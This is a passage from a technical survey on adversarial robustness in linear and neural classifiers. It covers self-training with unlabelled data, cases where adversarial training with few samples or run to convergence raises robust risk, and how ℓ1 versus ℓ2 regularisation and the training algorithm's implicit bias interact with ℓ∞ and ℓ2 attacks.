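The additional samples that robust learning needs can be unlabelled. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed this in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model for self-training, which averages a small labelled sample to get a first classifier, uses that classifier to label a large unlabelled sample, and then averages the newly labelled data. The first classifier may be wrong on up to a third of inputs. Wrong labels shrink the signal in the second average but don't remove it, while the noise keeps falling as the sample grows, so the weights still turn towards μ. If n₀ labelled samples are enough for this first classifier, self-training reaches a robust risk of 0.1% with those n₀ labels and on the order of n₀ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled inputs. Supervised averaging needs the same order of samples, all labelled,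 although the constant in Carmon and colleagues' guarantee for self-training is 72 times larger.

Self-training needs more unlabelled data when some of the inputs are irrelevant, meaning they contain no signal. If only a fraction α is relevant, the method needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs as it would if all were relevant, and therefore 1/α² times as many inputs in total. For example, if one input in ten is relevant, it needs a hundred times as many inputs.

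Two other papers from 2019 reached similar conclusions. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* proved that unlabelled data can match labelled data up to constant factors in a simple model. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues explain why by splitting the robust risk into an accuracy part and a stability part. The stability part measures whether an attack changes the prediction, which one can check without the correct label.

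Carmon and colleagues also tested the idea on neural networks. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to the CIFAR-10 training set raised accuracy from 55.4% to 62.5% on attacked images and from 84.9% to 89.7% on unaltered ones, compared with a similar method that didn't use them. Self-training without adversarial training reached 96.4% on unaltered images but 0% on attacked ones, so the extra data improved accuracy under attack only when combined with robust training. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, replacing the machine-generated labels with the true ones improved accuracy by at most one percentage point.

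## Adversarial training with few samples

When a training set has fewer samples than coordinates, adversarial training can produce a classifier with higher robust risk than ordinary training, even when training and testing use the same attacks. Clarysse and colleagues proved this for the data model in which the classes don't overlap. In the model where the label is the sign of a true score, adversarial training helps, but running it until it fits every training example gives a much higher robust risk than stopping early. In both cases the extra errors come from weight on noise coordinates.

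### How noise can separate a small sample

In the model of Clarysse and colleagues, the first coordinate equals yr/2, and the attacker can change only that coordinate, by less than r/2. The other coordinates are noise with variance 1. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is perfectly accurate and robust, so every error is a failure of learning.

Logistic regression trained by gradient descent on separable data approaches the maximum-ℓ2-margin classifier, which is the unit-length weight vector w that maximizes the smallest yᵢ(w·xᵢ) in the training set. The first coordinate adds w₁r/2 to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) for every example, so r/2 is the signal margin.

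If n is less than d − 1, the noise coordinates can also separate the training examples. There are more noise weights than examples, so some direction in the noise coordinates puts every example on its correct side, all at the same distance from the boundary. This direction is useless on new inputs because the noise is unrelated to the labels. For large samples, the examples' shared distance from the boundary is about √(d/n − 1), or 2 when d/n = 5. The largest margin attainable from noise alone, γ, is at least this large. Clarysse and colleagues proved that γ very probably lies between about √(d/n) − 1 and √(d/n) + 1, which is 1.24 to 3.24 when d/n = 5.

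Let w₂ be the ℓ2 norm of the noise weights. The smallest margin in the training set is then at most w₁r/2 + w₂γ. Under the constraint w₁² + w₂² = 1, this sum is largest when the weights are proportional to the two margins:

(w₁, w₂) ∝ (r/2, γ).

Adversarial training with budget ε lowers the signal margin of every training example by ε and leaves the noise unchanged. The solution becomes

(w₁, w₂) ∝ (r/2 − ε, γ).

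Training against a stronger attack therefore shifts weight from the only informative coordinate to the noise.

### A numerical example

Suppose the signal margin is 3, the noise margin is 2 and the attack budget is 2. Ordinary training gives weights proportional to (3, 2). On a new +1 input, the attack lowers the first coordinate from 3 to 1, so the score has mean 3 × 1 = 3 and standard deviation 2. The robust risk is 1 − Φ(1.5), or 6.7%. Adversarial training gives weights proportional to (1, 2). The attacked score then has mean 1 and the same standard deviation, so the robust risk is 1 − Φ(0.5), or 30.9%.

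Adversarial training does reduce the effect of the attack on the score, from 6 to 2. But it reduces the average score before the attack from 9 to 3, and the noise stays the same. With separate budgets for training and testing, the general formula is

robust risk = 1 − Φ( (r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test) / γ ).

Changing only the training budget in the example gives these results:

| Training budget | Weights (signal, noise) | Standard risk | Boundary error | Robust risk |
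|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 2) | 0.0003% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 | (2, 2) | 0.13% | 15.7% | 15.9% |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 6.7% | 24.2% | 30.9% |
| 2.5 | (0.5, 2) | 22.7% | 17.5% | 40.1% |

As the training budget grows, both parts of the robust risk, the standard risk and the boundary error, rise at first. At larger budgets the boundary error falls, because the classifier barely uses the coordinate under attack, but the standard risk rises faster. As the budget approaches 3, the boundary error falls to zero and the classifier does no better than guessing.

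### The theorem and the role of d/n

Clarysse and colleagues proved that whenever n < d − 1, the robust risk of the maximum-ℓ2-margin classifier increases strictly with the training budget. This holds for every test budget below r/2, including zero, so the standard risk increases too.

They also give a lower bound on the increase. Let

φ = ( √((d − 1)/n) − 1 − √(2 log(2/δ)/n) ) / (r/2 − ε_test).

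With probability at least 1 − δ, adversarial training raises the robust risk by at least

Φ( (r/2) / φ ) − Φ( (r/2 − ε_train) / φ ),

provided that the training budget stays below a cap. The published cap is slightly too high because the proof leaves out a factor of 2 in the exponent of the normal density. The correct cap is r/2 minus the value of φ with both minus signs in the numerator changed to plus.

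The bound is conservative. For d = 1,000, n = 50, a signal margin of 6, a training budget of 3 and a test budget of 4, it guarantees an increase of at least 2.6 percentage points with 95% probability, while the exact formula with a typical noise margin gives 8.1 points.

The ratio d/n determines the noise margin and therefore how much damage adversarial training does. The following are typical robust risks when the signal margin is 6 and both budgets are 4.

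| d/n | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | below 0.001% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 17.9% |
| 50 | 4.3% | 28.4% |
| 200 | 19.7% | 38.8% |
| 1,000 | 35.2% | 45.0% |

The gap peaks at about 24 percentage points near d/n = 60. It narrows at higher d/n because ordinary training also fails to find the signal. Simulations by Clarysse and colleagues with d = 10,000 show the same rise and fall.

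In this linear model, adversarial training stops being harmful once n exceeds roughly 2d, but it never becomes better than ordinary training. With that much data, noise alone can almost never separate the training examples, so any weight on the noise coordinates lowers the smallest margin. Both training methods then use only the first coordinate and make no errors.

### Only attacks on the signal do this

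The argument works only if the attack reduces the signal margin more than the noise margin. ℓ1 attacks can do this because the attacker changes only the coordinate with the largest weight. The noise weights are spread over many coordinates, so the largest weight is usually on the signal. Clarysse and colleagues extended their theorem to small ℓ1 attacks for this reason.

An ℓ2 attack lowers the score of every weight vector of length 1 by the same amount. Adversarial training therefore finds the same maximum-ℓ2-margin classifier as ordinary training, as long as the training examples remain separable under attack.

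An ℓ∞ attack mainly reduces the noise margin. With d = 1,000 and a budget of 0.05, it lowers a signal margin from 3 to 2.95. It lowers a margin along the noise direction that ordinary training finds from 2 to about 0.7, because the attacker can change all the noise coordinates at once. Adversarial training therefore shifts weight towards the signal.

### Experiments on images

Clarysse and colleagues looked for the same effect in image classifiers, using "directed attacks", which obscure the object itself. They used a version of the Waterbirds dataset, where a network tells water birds from land birds pasted onto random backgrounds. One attack brightens or darkens only the bird, and another adds motion blur to it. The bird stays recognisable in both cases.

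With 20 training images and the lighting attack, adversarial training had a robust error of 33.5%, compared with 29.1% for ordinary training. Both figures are for early stopping, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Under this attack, adversarial training did better than ordinary training only with more than about 200 images. Under motion blur, it did worse with 20 images but better with 50. This reversal is specific to these experiments, because the linear model predicts only that the harm disappears with more data, not that adversarial training starts to help.

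They also trained four networks on 500 images from CIFAR-10. The attack blacks out a 2 × 2 square of pixels at the most damaging position.

| Network | Standard error, ordinary → adversarial training | Robust error, ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 44% → 52% | 64% → 66% |
| ResNet50 | 45% → 53% | 62% → 68% |
| VGG11 | 40% → 48% | 55% → 63% |
| VGG16 | 41% → 50% | 60% → 65% |

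All four got worse on both measures, but the paper gives no margins of error here, and the two-point difference for ResNet34 could be chance. In a further test, searching more thoroughly for the worst mask during training raised the robust error. Research on other attacks usually finds the opposite, that training on weak attacks leaves a network vulnerable to strong ones.

In one experiment, Clarysse and colleagues trained a linear classifier, logistic regression, to distinguish two hand poses from 300 near-infrared images of 40,000 pixels each, again with square masks as the attack. Robust error rose with the size of the mask used in training. Plots of the weights showed that adversarial training had put more weight on the background, as the theory predicts.

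In the published version of the paper, Clarysse and colleagues added tests of undirected attacks on Waterbirds, and the results support the distinction between attack types. Against small ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on the whole image, adversarial training reduced robust error even with few samples, though it still raised standard error. They suggest, but did not test, that when data are scarce it may be better not to train on attacks that remove much of the class information, whatever attack the classifier will face later.

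### When adversarial training runs too long

Donhauser and colleagues studied attacks that change only the noise coordinates. The true weights are θ* = (1, 0, …, 0), and every training label is correct. Such an ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers a classifier's score by ε times the ℓ1 norm of its noise weights. The main experiment used ε = 0.1, with n = 1,000 training samples in d = 8,000 dimensions.

Adversarial training is far better than ordinary training in this setting, but training to convergence loses much of the benefit. Gradient descent eventually approaches the robust maximum-ℓ2-margin classifier, which maximizes the smallest margin after the attack. Donhauser and colleagues compared this classifier with ones trained with a ridge penalty, which adds λ‖w‖₂² to the adversarial loss, and with ones from earlier in the same training run. Both alternatives had clearly lower standard and robust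 risks. This problem is called robust overfitting, and earlier explanations mostly relied on noise in the data.

The paper shows the size of the gap only in plots. A calculation for large n and d, using the same kind of theory as the paper, gives approximately these values for the main experiment:

| Training method | Noise coordinates with weight | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
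| Ordinary, to convergence | all 7,999 | 41% | almost 100% |
| Adversarial, to convergence | about 500 | 7% | 30% |
| Adversarial, very strong ridge penalty | about 13 | 1.7% | 2.3% |

By this calculation, the ridge penalty reduces the robust risk by about 28 percentage points.

### Average margin and smallest margin

An example's margin under the true rule is its distance from the boundary, which is the absolute value of its first coordinate. This averages 0.80, but the smallest margin among 1,000 examples is typically about 0.001. To maximise the smallest margin, a classifier has to move the boundary away from the few closest examples, which it can do only by using the noise coordinates. In the calculation above, the robust maximum-margin classifier fits the noise in those examples and reaches a smallest margin of 0.26 under attack, far more than the true rule's.

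A strong ridge penalty changes the goal. It keeps the weights and therefore the scores z small, and for small scores the logistic loss is close to a straight line:

log(1 + e^(−z)) ≈ log 2 − z/2.

All examples then count equally, so training maximises the average margin under attack instead of the smallest one. In the limit of a strong penalty, the solution is the average of yᵢxᵢ with its noise entries soft-thresholded at ε. This is almost the same rule that worked well for sparse class means. The signal entry is about 0.80, and few noise entries exceed the threshold of 0.1.

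Early stopping works similarly. Gradient descent starts from zero weights, where the loss is also nearly linear. As the weights grow, examples with large margins contribute less to the loss, and those closest to the decision boundary increasingly determine the direction of training.

Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that the ridge penalty helps by making the weights sparser. In their simulations, the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm closely tracked the robust risk. They also derived formulas for both risks in the limit where n and d grow in a fixed ratio and ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The formulas confirm that the penalty helps, but they are too complicated to show why. *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ1-margin classifiers* (2022) reports a related contrast, in which maximising the smallest margin overfits wrong labels, while maximising the average margin under an ℓ1 constraint attains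 the best possible rate.

Donhauser and colleagues also found the problem in neural networks with one hidden layer, trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 3s. They first trained three test networks and removed every image that any of them needed more than 100 passes through the data to fit. On the cleaned data, early stopping still gave higher robust accuracy than training to convergence.

### What sparse true weights contribute

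Training against ℓ∞ attacks favours sparse weights, so Donhauser and colleagues chose a sparse true rule θ* to match. A ridge penalty normally spreads weight over many coordinates, but here it increases the influence of the sparsity-favouring part of the adversarial loss, because the classifier no longer has to fit the examples closest to the decision boundary.

This mechanism is absent under ℓ2 attacks because they penalise the ℓ2 norm of w, which does not favour sparse weights. In simulations with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the ridge penalty made almost no difference and the robust risk was high throughout.

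The paper's result for linear regression does not depend on sparsity, because rotating θ* changes nothing when the inputs are independent and have equal variance. The result covers ordinary training with a ridge penalty, under an ℓ2 attack that leaves the true score unchanged. If d exceeds n, training without a penalty finds the shortest weight vector that fits all the data. This vector captures only a fraction n/d of the true weights and also has error weights orthogonal to them, which the attacker can exploit. At d/n = 8 and ε = 0.4, the formula gives a squared error under attack of 1.09, in units where always predicting zero gives 1. A ridge penalty helps because it shrinks the error weights faster than it loses signal, but the improvement can be small. In this example, the best penalty brings the error only just below 1.

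### Attacks that act as label noise

Most adversarial training allows any attack within the budget, including those that push an example across the true boundary. At a budget of 0.1, an attack can push about 8% of examples across. Training keeps their original labels, which are wrong under the true rule after the attack.

This label noise could have caused the overfitting, so Donhauser and colleagues repeated the training with attacks that cannot cross the boundary. The robust risks were similar, and a ridge penalty still helped. Allowing attacks to cross the boundary matters little at this budget because it lets the attacker change only one more coordinate, while most of the damage comes from the combined effect of many noise coordinates.

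At larger attack budgets, attacks that cross the boundary can even improve unregularized training. With n = 1,000 and d = 500, these attacks eventually made it impossible to fit all the attacked examples. Training could then no longer reach the robust maximum-margin classifier, and the robust risk was lower than with attacks that do not cross the boundary.

In an experiment with n = 1,000, d = 8,000 and ε = 0.1, deliberately flipping a moderate share of the training labels also lowered the robust risk of training without a penalty. Donhauser and colleagues don't recommend this as a defence, because a well-chosen ridge penalty gave a lower robust risk at every noise level they tried.

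## Choosing the norm to regularise when the true weights are sparse

A ridge penalty shrinks the ℓ2 norm of the weights, while the damage from an ℓ∞ attack depends on their ℓ1 norm. This is a reason to penalise the ℓ1 norm when the attack is ℓ∞, but the better choice also depends on the attack budget and on how sparse the true weights and the inputs are. The choice of norm matters even without an explicit penalty, because most training algorithms favour weights that are small in some norm.

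### What the attack adds to a generalisation bound

One way to bound the difference between training and test error is to measure how well a class of classifiers can fit random labels. Each training example gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and we find the classifier in the class whose scores agree best with those signs. The average agreement per example is the Rademacher complexity of the class. If it is small, the test error of every classifier in the class is probably not much higher than its training error.

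Yin and colleagues in 2019 and Awasthi and colleagues in 2020 extended this method to attacked data. An ℓ∞ attack lowers the score of every example by the same amount, ε‖w‖₁. If the random signs were perfectly balanced, these reductions would cancel. But the average of n random signs is typically about 1/√n away from zero, and a classifier with a large ‖w‖₁ can exploit the imbalance. The attack therefore raises the complexity by at most

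(ε / (2√n)) × the largest ‖w‖₁ in the class.

If the class contains all weight vectors with ‖w‖₁ ≤ W, the extra term is εW/(2√n), whatever the dimension. If it instead contains all vectors with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W, ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W√d (when all weights have the same magnitude), so the extra term is εW√d/(2√n). With 10,000 coordinates, the second term is 100 times the first. Awasthi and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound on the complexity, so the factor √d is not an artefact of the proof.

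Both groups concluded that training should limit the dual norm of the attack, which is ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* that W matters as well, because it must be large enough for the class to contain a good classifier. If a good classifier needs many weights of similar size, its ℓ1 norm is much larger than its ℓ2 norm.

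### Sparse or dense truth, sparse or dense inputs

To compare the two norms, Tsilivis and colleagues assumed that a true rule w* classifies every input correctly even under attack. They then bounded the robust risk of classifiers that separate the training data under attack with the largest possible margin, measured relative to the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 norm. Up to constants and a term that depends only on n, the bounds are

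ℓ1: ‖w*‖₁ (largest |xᵢⱼ| × √(log d) + ε) / √n,

ℓ2: ‖w*‖₂ (largest ‖xᵢ‖₂ + ε√d) / √n.

These bounds need a fixed scale for w*, which could be set by requiring every attacked example to have a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The published statement omits this condition. Without it, multiplying w* by a small enough positive number would make the bounds arbitrarily small.

Call a vector dense if all its entries are of size about 1, and k-sparse if only k are and the rest are zero. An example of a sparse input is a text represented by the words it contains, because any one text uses few of the words in the dictionary. The four combinations give these bounds, each to be divided by √n:

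| True weights | Inputs | ℓ1 bound | ℓ2 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-sparse | dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| k-sparse | k-sparse | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |
| dense | k-sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| dense | dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd |

The first row is closest to the earlier examples, where a few coordinates carry signal and every coordinate is noisy. With d = 512 and k = 4, the ℓ1 bound is 10 and the ℓ2 bound is 45 without an attack, and they are 14 and 91 at ε = 1. The ℓ1 norm is the better choice with or without an attack, because a dense input already has a Euclidean length of about √d.

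In the second row, which bound is lower depends on the attack budget ε. Without an attack, the ℓ2 bound is 4 and the ℓ1 bound is 10. The bounds cross at about ε = 0.15, and at ε = 1 the ℓ2 bound is 49 and the ℓ1 bound is 14. The ℓ2 bound grows faster because the attacker can change all 512 entries of an input, even though only four are non-zero.

With dense true weights and sparse inputs, the ℓ2 norm is better even under an ℓ∞ attack. Without an attack, the bounds are 45 for ℓ2 and 1,279 for ℓ1. At ε = 1, they are 557 for ℓ2 and 1,791 for ℓ1. If a classifier used only a few coordinates, those coordinates would all be zero in most inputs.

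These are all upper bounds on the risk, with constants omitted, so a smaller bound doesn't prove that a method has a lower risk. For example, when the true weights and the inputs are both dense, the bounds show no advantage for ℓ1, but simulations show a large one.

### The norm that a training algorithm minimises

Most adversarial training has no explicit penalty, so if many classifiers separate the training data under attack, the algorithm determines which one training finds. Steepest descent algorithms take the step of a given length that lowers the loss fastest. Measuring length with the ℓ2 norm gives ordinary gradient descent, while the ℓ1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest derivative in absolute value.

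Tsilivis and colleagues proved that steepest descent in the ℓr norm approaches, in direction, the solution of

minimise ‖w‖ᵣ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖dual ≥ 1 for every training example.

Gradient descent therefore finds the robust separator with the smallest ℓ2 norm, and coordinate descent finds the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm. The theorem holds for the exponential loss with very small steps from any starting point, if some linear classifier separates the adversarially perturbed training data.

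The proof compares how fast the loss falls with how fast the weights grow. Let γ be the largest value of the smallest attacked margin divided by ‖w‖ᵣ. Moving towards the classifier that attains γ would raise every attacked margin by at least γ per unit of ℓr length. Steepest descent reduces the loss at least as quickly, so log(1/loss) grows by at least γ per unit of distance travelled. The smallest attacked margin is at least log(1/loss), so its ratio to ‖w‖ᵣ must be close to γ once the weights have grown large.

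A toy example shows how much the norm can matter. Suppose the training set is a single +1 example with a signal coordinate of 1 and 100 noise coordinates, each randomly 0.5 or −0.5. Under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1, coordinate descent puts all the weight on the signal. Gradient descent soft-thresholds the example at ε, which gives weights proportional to 0.9 on the signal and 0.4 in absolute value on each noise coordinate. In new inputs, the signal equals the label and the noise is again random. The gradient descent classifier misclassifies 31% of these inputs without an attack and 93% with one, while the coordinate descent classifier makes no errors in either case. But if one noise coordinate in the training example were larger in absolute value than the signal, coordinate descent would put all the weight on that coordinate and ignore the signal.

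From ε = 0.5, soft-thresholding removes all the noise weights in this example and the two algorithms agree. Something similar happens in general. An equivalent problem for gradient descent under ℓ∞ attacks is to minimise

‖w‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁

while separating the unaltered training data, where λ grows with ε. The attack supplies some ℓ1 penalty of its own, and the algorithm's ℓ2 preference matters less as the budget grows. At the largest budget for which the training data remain separable, every algorithm in the family finds an equally good separator, whichever norm measures the margin. The choice of algorithm therefore matters most at intermediate budgets.

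The way a model represents its weights can influence which norm training favours, just as the choice of algorithm can. A diagonal linear network writes each weight as wⱼ = aⱼ² − bⱼ² and trains aⱼ and bⱼ instead of wⱼ. It can represent the same classifiers as an ordinary linear model, but gradient descent favours a small sum of aⱼ² + bⱼ², and the smallest value of that sum for given weights is ‖w‖₁. In effect, weights that are already large grow faster, because the rate at which wⱼ changes is proportional to aⱼ² + bⱼ². Tsilivis and colleagues proved that training approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for the minimum ℓ1 norm. They expect it to reach the true minimum but did not prove this.

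### Simulations with four signal coordinates

To test these predictions, they trained linear classifiers on data with d = 512 and between 64 and 1,024 training examples. Each label was the sign of the score given by the true weights, and in the sparse case about four of the 512 true weights were non-zero. For each training set they found ε*, the largest ℓ∞ budget at which the data remain separable, then trained and tested with ε = ε*/4. All methods started from zero weights and stopped at the same training loss.

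With sparse true weights and dense inputs, coordinate descent and the diagonal network generalised better than gradient descent even without an attack, and their advantage grew under attack, as expected. The paper shows these differences only in plots. When both the true weights and the inputs were dense, the three methods performed about equally without an attack, but under attack their robust accuracies differed by more than 20 percentage points on the smallest training sets.

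With dense true weights and very sparse inputs, coordinate descent did not outperform gradient descent at some positive budgets, which is consistent with the third row of the table. In the dense case, coordinate descent trained at ε*/2 had better robust accuracy than gradient descent but worse standard accuracy, so the right norm for robustness can still reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

The design limits what we can conclude from these results in two ways. Larger training sets usually have smaller margins, so ε* falls as n grows, and robust accuracies at different sample sizes are measured under attacks of different strength. The bounds also require the true rule to withstand every attack, which it does not do here because many inputs in such data lie close to the true boundary.

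The choice of algorithm also mattered for neural networks, but the linear theory doesn't predict which one is best for them. Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount and is steepest descent in the ℓ∞ norm. In a linear model, sign descent favours weights of equal size, the opposite of sparsity. Yet sign descent had a robust accuracy 4.11 percentage points higher than gradient descent, averaged over three runs, in networks with one hidden layer trained to tell handwritten 2s from 7s at ε = 0.2. Gradient descent did better in convolutional networks. The differences were largest with few training images and large ε.

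### How the best penalty changes with the attack

Explicit penalties allow a finer comparison, because the order r of the norm can be any value from 1 up. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) derived exact error rates for adversarial training with a penalty λ × Σ|wⱼ|^r, in the limit where n and d grow in a fixed ratio. The inputs are independent normal variables, and the labels depend on a true score. They checked the formulas with simulations at d = 1,000.

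Without label noise, the standard risk in this model is the angle between the learned and the true weights, divided by 180 degrees. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the robust risk also depends on ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, the number of standard deviations by which the attack lowers the score. A good penalty therefore has to produce weights that point in the right direction and have a small ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. The attack budget ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so a value of 0.2 in the paper's units is a change of about 0.006 per coordinate when d = 1,000.

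At that budget and with few samples, an ℓ1 penalty gave a lower robust risk than ℓ2 or ℓ3 penalties, even after the researchers tuned the strength of each. The difference came from the boundary error. As n/d tends to zero, this error also tends to zero under an ℓ1 penalty but stays positive under the other two. Classifiers with few non-zero weights have a smaller norm ratio, so the attack moves their scores less. With so little data, though, every method's standard risk is close to one half.

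The ℓ1 penalty beat the ℓ2 penalty when the budget was large and n/d was small. With n = d, the best order r moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as the budget grew, so at intermediate budgets a penalty of order between 1 and 2 did better than either the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 penalty. For other attacks, the best order likewise approached that of the dual norm, which is r = 2 under ℓ2 attacks and r = 3 under ℓ3/2 attacks.

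The same principle holds when an attack can move inputs further in some directions than in others. In one experiment, the attack could move half of the coordinates about 1.6 times as far as the other half. The best penalty was 2.5 times as strong on the more exposed half, and its advantage over a uniform penalty increased with the attack budget.

The equations of Vilucchio and colleagues also cover sparse true weights, but their reported comparisons vary the attack, the sample size and the penalty, not the sparsity. The preference for r = 2 at small budgets should therefore not carry over to sparse problems. In the bounds of Tsilivis and colleagues for sparse truth and dense inputs, the ℓ1 norm already does better at ε = 0.

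### When the attack is too weak to remove the noise

When the true weights are sparse and the ridge penalty is very strong, ℓ∞ adversarial training soft-thresholds the noise weights at ε. Adding an ℓ1 penalty raises the threshold to ε + λ, where λ is proportional to the strength of the ℓ1 penalty. This penalty works like an additional attack budget during training because it and the attack both act through ‖w‖₁.

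On the data from Donhauser and colleagues' main experiment, a budget of ε = 0.1 removes almost all the noise weights. At ε = 0.02 most of them remain, and the robust risk is 72%. Adding an ℓ1 penalty with λ = 0.114 raises the threshold to 0.134, which is about the largest error that chance produces in a noise weight, and reduces the robust risk to less than 0.1%.

With sparse true weights, the extra penalty is therefore most useful when the attack is weak compared with the sampling noise. This is consistent with the finding that the best norm order falls from 2 to 1 as the attack grows. In the limit that Vilucchio and colleagues studied, an attack budget of 0.2 at n = d is only a fifth of the typical random error in a single weight, so the attack cannot remove the noise by itself.

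### Regression and the lasso

Linear regression shows more directly why the ℓ1 norm works better when the true weights are sparse. Suppose four of the 10,000 true weights equal 1 and the rest are zero. Suppose also that the inputs are independent with variance 1, and that there are 100 training examples without label noise. Infinitely many weight vectors fit these examples exactly. The one with the smallest ℓ2 norm compares with the true weights as follows:

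| Weights | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm | Share of the true weights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ℓ2 norm | about 0.2 | about 16 | about 1% |
| True weights | 2 | 4 | 100% |

An ℓ2 penalty is lower for the useless solution, whose ℓ2 norm is a tenth that of the true weights. An ℓ1 penalty is lower for the true weights, which are also a quarter as sensitive to an ℓ∞ attack.

Xing and colleagues proved that this failure affects adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks when d grows much faster than n. The training loss under attack converges to zero, while the error under attack on new data converges to that of a model that always predicts zero. Both can happen because the fitted weights have a very small ℓ2 norm. An attack then barely changes the predictions, but predictions on new inputs are close to zero even without an attack.

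Xing and colleagues proved that if the true weights are sparse enough, adding an ℓ1 penalty to the adversarial loss, as the lasso does for ordinary regression, makes the learned weights and their risk under attack converge to the best possible values. Under an ℓ2 attack, the reason to use an ℓ1 penalty is the sparsity of the true weights. The attack itself favours an ℓ2 penalty, because the dual norm of ℓ2 is ℓ2. The dual norm of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, so under an ℓ∞ attack both the attack and the sparsity favour an ℓ1 penalty. If the true weights are dense, an ℓ∞ attack still favours ℓ1, but the weights do not.

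### Why ℓ∞ adversarial training can produce sparse weights by itself

Ribeiro and colleagues showed that ℓ∞ adversarial training for linear regression gives sparse solutions without any added penalty. The attacked squared loss for one example is

( |yᵢ − w·xᵢ| + ε‖w‖₁ )².

Suppose d exceeds n and some weight vector fits the training data exactly. Let ŵ be the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, and let r be the average absolute error of any other w. Allowing some error can make the ℓ1 norm smaller, but only in proportion to that error. By linear programming duality, there is a constant c, fixed by the training data, such that ‖w‖₁ ≥ ‖ŵ‖₁ − cr. The average loss is therefore at least

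( ε‖ŵ‖₁ + (1 − εc) r )²

for any budget below 1/c. This expression is smallest at r = 0, where it equals the loss of ŵ. Below that budget, adversarial training thus selects the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. At least one such fit has no more than n non-zero weights.

Gradient descent does poorly in classification, even though the attack enters the loss through ‖w‖₁ as it does in regression, because the loss functions differ. In regression, the targets fix the scale of the weights, so an exact fit with a larger ℓ1 norm has a higher loss, and any algorithm that minimises the loss has to find the sparse solution. In classification, scaling up the weights of any robust separator drives the logistic or exponential loss to zero. Minimising the loss therefore does not single out one robust separator, and the result depends partly on the algorithm's implicit bias, which for gradient descent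 is towards a small ℓ2 norm.

Even in regression, a solution with n non-zero weights can have far more than the k in the true rule. If the labels are noisy, fitting them exactly means fitting the noise, which requires weight on noise coordinates. Xing and colleagues found that fitting the data exactly also prevents convergence to the best weights under weak ℓ∞ attacks, and that a lasso penalty again helps. They add that adversarial training generally needs smaller steps, and more of them, for ℓ∞ attacks than for ℓ2 attacks.

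Training against ℓ2 attacks has no comparable tendency to set weights to zero. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studied regression with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each new example. Let q be the ratio of ‖w‖₂ to the root mean squared error on unaltered inputs. If q settles down during training, then in high dimension the weights along each principal direction of the data approach those of ridge regression,

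w = (Σ + κI)⁻¹Σθ*, with κ = (ε² + ε√(2/π)/q) / (1 + ε√(2/π) q).

By this result, the weights that an ordinary training algorithm learns have the same form as the best weights against an ℓ2 attack. Early in training, when the weights are small and the errors large, q is small and the effective penalty κ is strong. The penalty weakens as the fit improves. If the coordinates are independent with equal variance, the formula only rescales θ*, so coordinates with small true weights keep their share of the total.

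### Keeping only the largest weights

A cruder way to obtain sparse weights is to train a classifier normally and then delete most of its weights. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (Shi and Ding, 2019) tested this with a support vector machine, in the two-class Gaussian model with d = 361 and 4,000 training examples. One coordinate had class means of ±m, the other 360 were pure noise, and all 361 had variance 1. The "sparse SVM" kept the ten weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.

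The attack was partly consistent. Its total ℓ2 length was at most 5.7, but it could move an input by at most 0.3m along the direction of the class means. The ideal classifier has a robust risk of 8.1% at m = 2 under this second limit. Without it, the attack could erase the signal completely at that m, and no classifier would do better than guessing.

The weights must be very accurate to reach that figure. Shi and Ding's formula gives a standard risk of 2.4% for a classifier whose weights point 10 degrees away from the ideal direction, which is almost the same as the optimum of 2.3%. The classifier's robust risk is 35%, because the attacker can use nearly the whole budget on the noise coordinates. The robust risk approaches the optimum only if the angle shrinks faster than 1/√d, while the standard risk does so whenever the angle tends to zero.

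In their simulations, the ordinary support vector machine had a much higher robust risk than the ideal classifier, while the sparse version's risk was very close to the ideal classifier's. They then rotated the class means so that all 361 coordinates carried equal signal. The rotation didn't change the problem's difficulty, but the sparse version now failed. After the rotation, any ten coordinates hold only 10/361 of the squared length of the mean vector, so at m = 2 even the best classifier restricted to ten coordinates misclassifies 37% of unaltered inputs.
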